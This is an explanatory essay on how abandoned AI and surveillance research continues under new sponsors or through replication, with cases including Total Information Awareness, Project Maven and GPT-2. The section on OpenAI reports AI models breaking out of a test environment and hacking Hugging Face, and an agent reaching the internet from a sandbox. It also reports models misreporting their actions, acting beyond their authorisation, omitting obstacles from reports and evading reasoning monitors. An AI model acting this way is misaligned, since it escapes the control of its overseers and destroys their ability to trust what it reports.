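# How abandoned AI research continues elsewhere, and how it can be tracked

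## What remains when an AI research line is abandoned

A research line in artificial intelligence (AI) is a connected body of work on one method or system, such as a way of training models or a surveillance tool. It is abandoned when its sponsor, usually a government or company, decides to stop funding it, whatever the reason. The work may then end for good, or another agency, a rival company, a foreign government or a few former employees may continue it, openly or in secret. Which of these happens depends largely on what the sponsor leaves behind, since a decision to stop rarely destroys everything the work has produced.

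Whether someone else continues abandoned work matters most when the sponsor stopped because the work was dangerous. A government that bans a weapon minds a great deal if others keep developing it, whereas a company that drops a dull product may not much mind if someone else makes it.

### Training, weights and computing power

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A program gives the network a stretch of text with the next word hidden, measures how far off the network's guess is, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this across trillions of words. The final numbers, called weights, make up the finished model, and anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run it. Running the model is called inference.

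Developers usually train AI models in stages. The first stage, training on a huge amount of text, produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. Later stages turn the base model into a usable product, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. A developer can run reinforcement learning many times from the same base model and get a different product each time.

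A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP measures how much computing a training run used. For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives the total for the first stage:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight per token, two to make each prediction and four to calculate the corrections. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak.

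Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running at 40% of their peak perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they finish in about 17 days. At two bytes per weight, the resulting file takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive and takes perhaps an hour to copy.

### Four ways of ending a line

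In a budget cut, a legislature, ministry or funding agency stops paying for the research, but the research remains legal. The scientists can take the idea to another agency or a private investor, and a contractor may keep both its team and its code. Legislators sometimes forbid an agency to spend any money on the work, but the ban applies only to the agencies they name.

Corporate withdrawal is a decision by a company's management to give up a product, a contract or a whole field, because the work loses money or because staff, customers or the public object. The decision binds the company, and employment contracts and intellectual property rights limit what departing staff may take with them. The customer can still hire another supplier.

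A safety pause also comes from the developer, which halts training, testing or release because it thinks a system or its own controls are not safe enough. Unlike other halts, a pause comes with a condition for starting again. Unless a regulator is involved, the company that set the condition also judges whether it has met it. Competitors are free to continue during the pause.

A parliament or regulator can impose a legal ban, or states can agree to one by treaty. It binds everyone in the jurisdiction, including people who never worked on the line, and violators face penalties. It is therefore the only one of the four that directly restricts someone who wants to continue the research. But national law mostly applies only within the country's borders, and a treaty binds only the states that join it, which must then enforce it at home.

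These categories overlap in practice. A company can say it dropped a research line out of caution when its reasons were commercial, and a pause becomes a withdrawal if the work never resumes.

### What is left over

Eight things commonly outlast the decision to stop.

| What remains | Can someone copy it? | Does it decay? | Who holds it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Yes, freely | The text does not, though better methods overtake it | Everyone |
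| Code | Yes, given access | Yes, as the software around it changes | The sponsor or contractor; everyone, if they published it |
| Data | Yes, though licences and privacy law may forbid it | Slowly, as the world it describes changes | The sponsor and whoever supplied it |
| Weights | Yes, exactly, as a file | No, though newer models overtake them | The sponsor; everyone, for an open-weight model |
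| Chips | No | Yes, through wear and the arrival of faster chips | The sponsor or a cloud company |
| Staff | No, but they can move | The team disperses | Other employers can hire them |
| Tacit knowledge | Only by working with people who have it | Yes, once people stop practising | Members of the team |
| Knowledge that the method works | Yes, at once | No | Anyone who has heard |

A successor who has only the publications must replicate the system, which means rebuilding it from what is publicly known. Code and data shorten this work, and weights can remove most of it, at least for a successor who only wants to use the system. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights, the sponsor's decision to stop doesn't take the existing model away from anyone.

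Chips remain after a research line is abandoned, but they preserve nothing of the research. The sponsor can immediately move them to another project, and anyone who continues the research has to find their own. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn from practice and from colleagues, and that documents do not fully record. Of everything that remains, it is what a sponsor is most likely to lose without noticing, because no inventory lists it.

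Knowing that a method works changes how much a successor is willing to spend on it. In an invented example, an attempt at a new method costs $100 million, and a research manager gives it a 20% chance of success. The expected cost per success is $100 million ÷ 0.2, or $500 million. Then a rival shows that the method works, and the manager raises the chance to 70%. The expected cost falls to about $143 million, although the manager has learned nothing about how the rival did it. A sponsor that abandons the research cannot take this knowledge back, and publicly announcing the abandonment may spread it further.

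Weights are different, because a sponsor that has never released them can lock them up or delete them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, locked up a research prototype that it had never meant to release. The prototype was one of the OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Encrypting a model does not delete it, so whoever holds the key can restore it.

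### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI stopped a much more visible release. On Monday 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October as the next step after GPT-6 Astra. The model was to go into ChatGPT and into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

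The problem was alignment, the degree to which a system does what people want. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a detailed retelling of The Wall Street Journal's story, lists two ways in which the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest in telling users which actions it had and had not taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services where this may have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from lazily giving up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but Rai quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

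OpenAI stopped the model's public release but reportedly kept its base, the expensive part. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), another summary of the Journal's report, the company expected to use the base for further rounds of reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series. It also planned to research the root causes of the faults. If those faults came from reinforcement learning, as behavioral faults often do, repeating that stage on the same base is the obvious fix and far cheaper than starting again.

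The shelving is separate from two halts in training that OpenAI made in the same months, though they are easy to confuse. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced this in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also paused some inference in its research clusters, including runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research".

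The other halt came in September, after an AI agent reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI has since resumed training its most advanced models, but with internet access blocked until it thinks its safeguards are adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (24 October). InfoCity says the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, presumably because the model had already finished training.

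On 17 November, 50 days after the shelving, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a companion for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's "new frontier model for your hardest projects". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also claimed to have beaten its rival Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg does not say whether GPT-6.2 Astra grew out of the 6.1 base. The plan that InfoCity describes and the short gap make this plausible, but it is not proven.

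It is also unclear whether OpenAI repaired the faults. On the same day it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the results of its safety tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This looks closely related to the dishonest reporting that contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore indicate a decline in alignment, because tests become less trustworthy as models learn to recognise them. These comparisons are all with GPT-6 Astra, so they do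 not show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6.1 Astra.

The research line continued to advance in capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on its own risk scale. Headlines saying OpenAI was "shelving" or "scrapping" a model were accurate about GPT-6.1 Astra but would mislead anyone who took them to describe the research. By December 2026, users had GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra had never gone on sale, and the work on both had stayed at OpenAI. As far as public accounts show, outsiders received only the last item in the table, the knowledge that such a model was possible and roughly what was wrong with it.

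### Two claims about what happens next

People who argue over pauses and bans tend to hold one of two views about abandoned work. The first is that stopping only hands the work to others, because papers and weights are easy to copy, staff can change employers, and rivals want whatever the sponsor gave up. On this view, the sponsor loses its influence over the technology and the world becomes no safer. OpenAI's response to the GPT-6.1 Astra story reflects some of this worry. According to Reporter.gr, a spokesperson told reporters that the company wanted policies covering the whole industry, not just one firm.

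The opposing view is that most research lines slow down or stop when they lose their sponsor. The parts that are easy to copy are seldom enough, because the work also needs chips, a team and money. Many lines also had only one customer, and if nobody else was willing to pay for the work before the sponsor left, anyone seems unlikely to start afterwards.

The two views predict different histories. If stopping merely shifts the work to others, the record should contain identifiable successors who reached the same ability within a few years. If sponsors are essential, it should contain long gaps, weaker imitations and many projects that nobody revived. The length of the delay matters as well as the final outcome. A ban that a successor overcomes after ten years has failed in one sense, but it has still delayed the ability by a decade. GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence either way, because its sponsor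 never left.

Counting how often abandoned AI research continues is difficult. Any collection of well-known examples will probably overstate it, because a line that someone openly revived leaves a successor to write about, while a line that died usually leaves a budget entry and some old papers. Secret continuation biases the count in the opposite direction, because outsiders can't tell a successfully hidden project from one that ended.

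## Government AI programmes that moved to another sponsor

When a legislature closes one agency's programme, another agency may still want the results and have its own, sometimes secret, budget to pay for them. This happened to Total Information Awareness (TIA), an American programme for finding terrorists by searching personal records, which Congress abolished in 2003.

### Total Information Awareness

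TIA was the idea of John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. On 15 October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks, he proposed it to the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon. He called his presentation "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). In 2002 DARPA hired him to run a new Information Awareness Office.

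Poindexter reasoned that a plot leaves traces in ordinary records, such as visa applications, car rentals, airline tickets and credit card purchases. Software would search these records for suspicious combinations. Nearly everyone in them is innocent, so even a fairly accurate search would mostly flag innocent people. An Associated Press report carried by CBS News, *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*, quotes one of Poindexter's researchers acknowledging that "high numbers of false positives can result".

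TIA was a bundle of projects built around a prototype that tied their tools together. The consulting firm Hicks & Associates won a $19 million contract in late 2002 to build the prototype. Genoa II was software to help teams of analysts and officials anticipate attacks. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, made up of 18 data-mining projects, looked for connections in scattered records. Genisys scanned government and commercial databases for signs of terrorist planning.

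In September 2003, Congress finished the bill that ended the Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA) programme. Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the opposition, said "The lights are out" in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). Section 8131 of the bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred spending on TIA under that act or any other. It defined TIA to include the individual components that DARPA had developed and "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government.

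But the same section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". A classified annex described these tools, and the intelligence budget funded them. Agencies could deploy them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Those limits applied only to deployment, so agencies could keep developing the tools. A July 2003 House text, reproduced in beSpacific's *Limitations on Total Information Awareness Program Deployment*, would also have restricted transfers of ready-to-use TIA components between agencies, but the final section has no such clause.

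In September 2003, the public could tell that part of TIA would continue, but not which part, where, or under what name. *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (2003), released by Senator Ron Wyden's office on the day of the conference report, noted that intelligence agencies could still use TIA's tools for foreign intelligence. Fox News reported that Congress had moved some of the research to other agencies but would not name them.

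### How reporters traced the transfer

Those details took more than two years to emerge. In February 2004, Sniffen (2004), in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, cited congressional, federal and research officials who confirmed that intelligence offices had received some of Poindexter's projects. People with direct knowledge of the contracts told him that the surviving projects included some of the 18 on link discovery. Three weeks later, Sniffen (2004) reported that two privacy-protection projects had not survived.

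In February 2006, the reporter Shane Harris revealed the new names in *TIA Lives On*, an investigation for National Journal. He found that two of TIA's most important components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small research body at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The TIA prototype had become "Basketball" and Genoa II had become "Topsail".

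Harris had e-mails from inside Hicks & Associates. Brian Sharkey, an executive there who had helped Poindexter launch TIA, told subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that much of their previous work would continue. Another employee reminded staff that TIA had been terminated and to refer to it as such. Intelligence sources confirmed that the new sponsor was ARDA.

Public documents supported the e-mails. A Pentagon list of agreements for fiscal year 2004 described Basketball as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" that would give early warning and help officials make decisions. The 2002 contract documents had described the TIA prototype in identical terms. In October 2005, a government press release announced a $3.7 million contract for Topsail with SAIC, a large defence company that owned Hicks & Associates. The release described the work in almost the same words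 used earlier for Genoa II.

| Part of TIA | What happened after the vote | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype system | Became Basketball at ARDA, with full funding until at least September 2004 | National Journal |
| Genoa II | Became Topsail at ARDA; the Air Force laboratory that ran its contracts was cancelling it by early 2006 | National Journal |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Some of its 18 projects went to intelligence agencies; officials would not identify them | CBS News |
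| Privacy software for Genisys | Ended; ARDA declined an offer to adapt it | Sniffen |
| Disease surveillance, two wargaming projects, automatic translation | Stayed at DARPA openly, with permission from Congress | Congressional Record |
| FutureMAP, a betting market on terrorist attacks | The Pentagon had already dropped it in the summer of 2003 | Office of Senator Ron Wyden |

Basketball and Topsail inherited nearly everything from their predecessors, including the money, the contractor, its staff and the software, often under the same contracts. The work had barely stopped, so there was little to rebuild. Topsail did not last long, however. When Harris asked about it, a spokesman for the Air Force laboratory said that it was being cancelled "due to lack of funds". Harris could not establish whether Basketball was still running.

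Two other common claims rest on inference. One is that officials renamed the projects to hide them. This is plausible, and Harris wrote that it was "apparently" the reason, but he produced no document that gives a motive. The other is that the NSA used TIA's tools in its warrantless eavesdropping on Americans, which had become a scandal shortly before his article. The aims were similar and ARDA was inside the NSA, but Harris wrote that his documents did not show that the tools were used this way. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, denied that the NSA had used them for domestic eavesdropping as part of his research, but said he could not speak to what it had done separately.

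Democracy Now! broadcast an exchange from a Senate hearing that month in which Wyden asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had recently stepped down as NSA director, asked to answer in closed session. His request suggests there was something classified to discuss, which may have been no more than the transfer itself.

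ARDA started its own $64 million data-mining programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, in the autumn of 2002, a year before Congress voted to end TIA's funding. The programme used some of the same researchers as TIA, and Congress let it continue. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors intelligence agencies, told the Associated Press that the affair looked "like a shell game". But ARDA's programme would probably have existed without TIA, so its survival shows that the government still wanted the capability, not that TIA had continued under another sponsor.

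### Tools that survived without their safeguards

The privacy software fared worse than the data mining. Teresa Lunt of the Palo Alto Research Center had been developing a system for Genisys that hid identities in the records under review, restricted analysts to data they were authorised to see, and kept a permanent log to catch abuse. After the vote, she offered to adapt it for ARDA. According to Sniffen, ARDA and other agencies turned her down because Congress had ended the original project. Lunt said that ARDA wanted to stay out of "any area Congress doesn't want to fund".

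Congress had voted to protect privacy, but that vote became the reason for refusing privacy software, while the exemption let the data mining go ahead. Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon University had built similar protections for the disease surveillance project. She presented them to officials who she had heard might continue the work, but "they came through with zero dollars". ARDA said it obeyed all privacy laws and had given its researchers no government or private data, but would not say whether it was funding any privacy research.

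An NSA project called ThinThread had already lost its safeguards in much the same way. The agency developed it in the 1990s to better sort large volumes of phone and e-mail data, and it included a tool that mapped who was in contact with whom. ThinThread encrypted American phone numbers, which analysts could ask to see only after finding evidence of a threat, and automatically monitored how analysts used the system.

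Hayden, then the NSA's director, ended ThinThread about three weeks before the September 11 attacks and backed a rival system, Trailblazer. He later said that ThinThread could not handle the volume of modern communications, but that the agency had used many of its elements in later systems. Its contact-mapping tool reportedly became part of MAINWAY, the NSA's database of phone records. The agency dropped ThinThread's encryption of American numbers and its monitoring of analysts.

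The people behind ThinThread did not move with the software. Several of them left the NSA and complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste on Trailblazer. They said ThinThread could have operated within the law, but Hayden wrote that government lawyers had refused to let him deploy it even with the encryption. If he is right, the safeguards never met the legal requirements they were designed to meet, which would make it less surprising that the agency discarded them.

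In both cases the new user took the parts it needed for its work without the parts that restricted it. Poindexter developed his privacy tools partly to appease critics, and the work had fewer critics once it moved to a classified budget. A sponsor that abandons research because it might be misused should therefore not assume that a successor will keep the safeguards.

### Project Maven and the departure of Google

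The Pentagon, Project Maven's sponsor, never abandoned it, although the project is often described as a research line that survived its abandonment. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to detect and track objects and people in aircraft and satellite images and video. Google supplied image-recognition software under a small contract, reportedly worth about $9 million. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and that June the company told staff it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019.

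The Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers. According to press reports over the following years, these included Anduril, Amazon, Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir. Palantir became by far the most important. Its Maven Smart System gathers data from sensors and intelligence reports on one screen, where users can identify targets and weigh their options.

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. The contract would extend the Maven system to thousands of users at five military commands, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence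 secretary, ordered that the system become a "program of record" by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plans.

Use rose even faster during the war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior Pentagon official who said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. His office is responsible for the system, so his account of how much it helped is not independent. Stanley also said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). From 1 October the Marine Corps offered accounts to authorised staff at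 every level of the commands its licence covers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

The goal, the budget and the customer carried over after Google left. Palantir brought its own platform, and it is not publicly known how much of Google's software, if any, remained in use. Part of the original project moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and became a separate programme there in 2023. The Maven Smart System is a much broader product than the video-analysis tool that Google's employees objected to. It is continued research only in a loose sense, because the Pentagon changed suppliers and then greatly expanded what it was buying.

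Replacing Palantir would be far harder than replacing Google was. Google provided one component of an experimental project, whereas many commands increasingly use Palantir's software for their daily work. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir's system became the military's main command platform, "that would lock them in for a decade". A supplier the military depends on this much can disrupt a programme more by leaving, but it would also lose far more money.

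### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon came into conflict with Anthropic, another of Maven's suppliers. Maven relied on Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow every lawful use of their models, but Anthropic would not agree to two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human in control.

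On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement respected similar limits, although the company had accepted the wording on lawful use. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

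By September, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for AI tools, had added models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI alongside Google's Gemini, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Google was therefore supplying AI to the military again, eight years after leaving Maven. In 2025, it had dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

This too was a change of supplier. The customer and its requirements stayed the same, but OpenAI and xAI did not receive Claude's weights or Anthropic's code or staff, and Anthropic went on developing Claude for its other customers. The Pentagon could switch because several companies had already built comparable models for their own reasons. A refusal like Anthropic's can keep one company's model out of a use its makers object to, but it stops the use itself only if no competitor is able and willing to step in. The refusal may still delay the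 customer, since engineers have to fit a different model into existing software and test it again.

### Lines that faded or changed form

Other government programmes had no new sponsor ready to take over. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. The machines were meant to draw conclusions from facts and logical rules, rather than follow a list of instructions as most computers do, and many processors would search for answers at once. The project spent around 54 billion yen, and Japan's electronics companies lent engineers to its central laboratory.

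The engineers built working machines, but few customers wanted them. Ordinary computers were getting faster and cheaper every year, and writing useful sets of rules was slow and difficult. The ministry let the main project end in 1992. It then gave away the software and paid for a short follow-on project that adapted it to ordinary computers. The laboratory closed in 1995.

A successor could have used the published papers, free code and trained engineers at several large companies, and no ban prevented it. Some of the ideas continued in academic work on programming languages, and the engineers took their experience back to their employers, but no one carried on the attempt to replace ordinary computers with logic machines. The case counts against the view that research continues wherever its results are easy to copy, because almost everything needed was available but no one had a reason to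 pay for more work.

More of the work on DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle survived, although little of it continued as a programme. The vehicle was a large eight-wheeled robot that the defence company Martin Marietta built in the mid-1980s. It tracked the road with cameras and a laser scanner, and onboard computers worked out how to steer. In 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. It became several times faster over the next two years, but shadows and changes in light could still disrupt its road tracking, and DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s.

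Carnegie Mellon University, which had been working on self-driving vehicles with money from the same DARPA programme, continued the work. One of its vans steered using a small neural network trained on human driving. In 1995 a later car crossed the United States with a computer steering for about 98% of the distance, while people worked the accelerator and brakes. DARPA returned to the field with prize races between 2004 and 2007, and Google hired engineers from leading teams for the self-driving car project it began in 2009.

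A community of researchers kept pursuing the goal, but without Martin Marietta's robot or most of its software. If a continued line of research must keep the same technology, the robot was a dead end, but if a shared goal and community are enough, the research took about twenty years and several new sponsors to get from a slow robot on an empty road to cars that could cope with traffic.

### Why lists of survivals mislead

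TIA and Maven appear in many discussions of cancelled research because secret transfers and programmes later used in war attract press coverage. Projects that ended for good get less attention, so cancelled research can seem to continue more often than it does. A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be.

Let p be the true share of abandoned projects that someone continues. Let a be the chance that a continued project becomes well known, and b the chance that a dead one does. The share of survivors among the well-known cases is then:

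share = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of abandoned projects continue elsewhere, and that 80% of those become well known, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of 100 abandoned projects, a list of the well-known ones would include 16 that continued and 8 that did not. Two-thirds of the listed projects would have continued, more than three times the true rate. Adding more well-known cases would not correct this bias, because they would be selected in the same way.

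Reports that a large programme has continued can also be misleading, because they may be true when only one of its parts has survived. If a programme has ten parts, and each has an independent 15% chance of finding a new sponsor, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. It would then usually be accurate to report that the programme continues, even though 85% of its parts would, on average, have ended. TIA was this kind of programme, but such a report would be fairer for TIA than for most because the parts that found new sponsors were among its most important.

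Whether a project counts as surviving also depends on when it is checked. Topsail had a new contract in October 2005 but was on its way to cancellation four months later. Official labels can hide work that continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* correctly lists the TIA programme as discontinued, but a researcher who relied on that label would miss both Basketball and Topsail.

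A fairer study would trace every project in an agency's budget for a single year, whether or not it later became famous, over the following decade. It would record separately whether each project's money, staff, software and goal carried over. Secrecy would still leave gaps. Even for TIA, one of the most closely examined cancellations of its time, congressional officials refused to tell the Associated Press which projects they had ended and which they had moved.

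## Replication from published work

Unlike the agency that took over TIA's tools, most potential successors have never met the original team and have to replicate its system from its publications. Replication begins only if someone wants the result enough, and how long it takes depends partly on how fully the team described its work.

### How an outsider rebuilds a method

Replication usually starts when other researchers learn that something works. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company had trained it simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the trained model because it feared misuse, and released a much smaller version. But every other laboratory could already learn from the announcement that a large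 network and a lot of text were enough to produce such a model.

The replicator then looks for gaps in the description. OpenAI's paper gave the network's design and its size, 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI did not publish its training code, and the paper left out details such as how long training had lasted. The replicator fills gaps like these from related papers, or by running small trials to see which guess works best.

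Replicating a model also requires data and computing. OpenAI had built its dataset from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted. It described this method but did not release the text, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, used the same method to build their own version. Google gave them the computing, worth roughly $50,000. In August 2019 they released a model the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy of delay relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

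Finally, the replicator has to test the new system against the original. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained his own 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 by June 2019. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the run took about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips that was more powerful than OpenAI's machine. In a later post, *Addendum*, he reported that his model was nearly identical to the original in its technical details but performed significantly worse. Only testing revealed that something missing from the published description had affected the result.

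A common test for language models is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In *Part 1* (2020) of a blog series on language models, a programmer reported a perplexity of 21 for a replica of the smallest GPT-2, compared with 17 for OpenAI's original. The replica was trained for only about an eighth as many steps, which probably explains much of the difference.

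This programmer could run both models on the same text because OpenAI had released the small one. If the owner of an abandoned system releases no version of it, a replicator can only compare results with the published scores, which may come from tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

### How long replication has taken

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019. By then, as OpenAI acknowledged, others had released larger language models. Withholding the model had kept it out of general use for about six months, until the Brown team published its version.

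GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and far fewer groups could afford to copy it. Ben Cottier studied its spread in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a series for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He found that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3. It was also the first model of equal quality whose weights outsiders could get.

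DeepMind did not announce Gopher until December 2021, about a year after training it, so anyone who followed only published work would have thought that OpenAI's lead lasted a year and a half. DeepMind was already working on large language models, so Gopher was not a copy of GPT-3 in the ordinary sense. Before OPT-175B, most organisations that had a model like GPT-3 had developed it incrementally through their own research.

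AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, RNA and drug molecules. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in May 2024 without the code, and outsiders could use it only through a website with a daily limit. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September. In November DeepMind released its code and offered the weights to academics on request, and within days researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 with its training code. The AlphaFold 3 paper had described the method in detail, and the main training data were in a public archive of protein structures, so outsiders had unusually little to work out for themselves.

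OpenAI published much less about o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. When it released a preview in September 2024, it showed that more reinforcement learning and more thinking time both improved results, but hid the model's reasoning and most details of the method. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and its weights. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation, training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so the four-month gap may not show how long replication from published work alone takes.

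| Original | Successor | Interval | What the original's owner held back at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Full weights, training code, data |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | Weights, training code |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Weights, training code |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | Weights, code |
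| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Weights, reasoning text, most of the method |

These owners withheld their work but had not abandoned it. They kept developing and advertising it, and their rivals badly wanted it. The intervals therefore show how quickly motivated competitors can catch up, which is close to the best case for replication.

### The lag of open-weight models

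Regular measurements now track how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, whose owners keep the weights private. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

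"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as equal if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. But their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the generous standard may well treat them as equal.

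Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Closed laboratories also don't release some of their best models, so those models have no scores. Epoch's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

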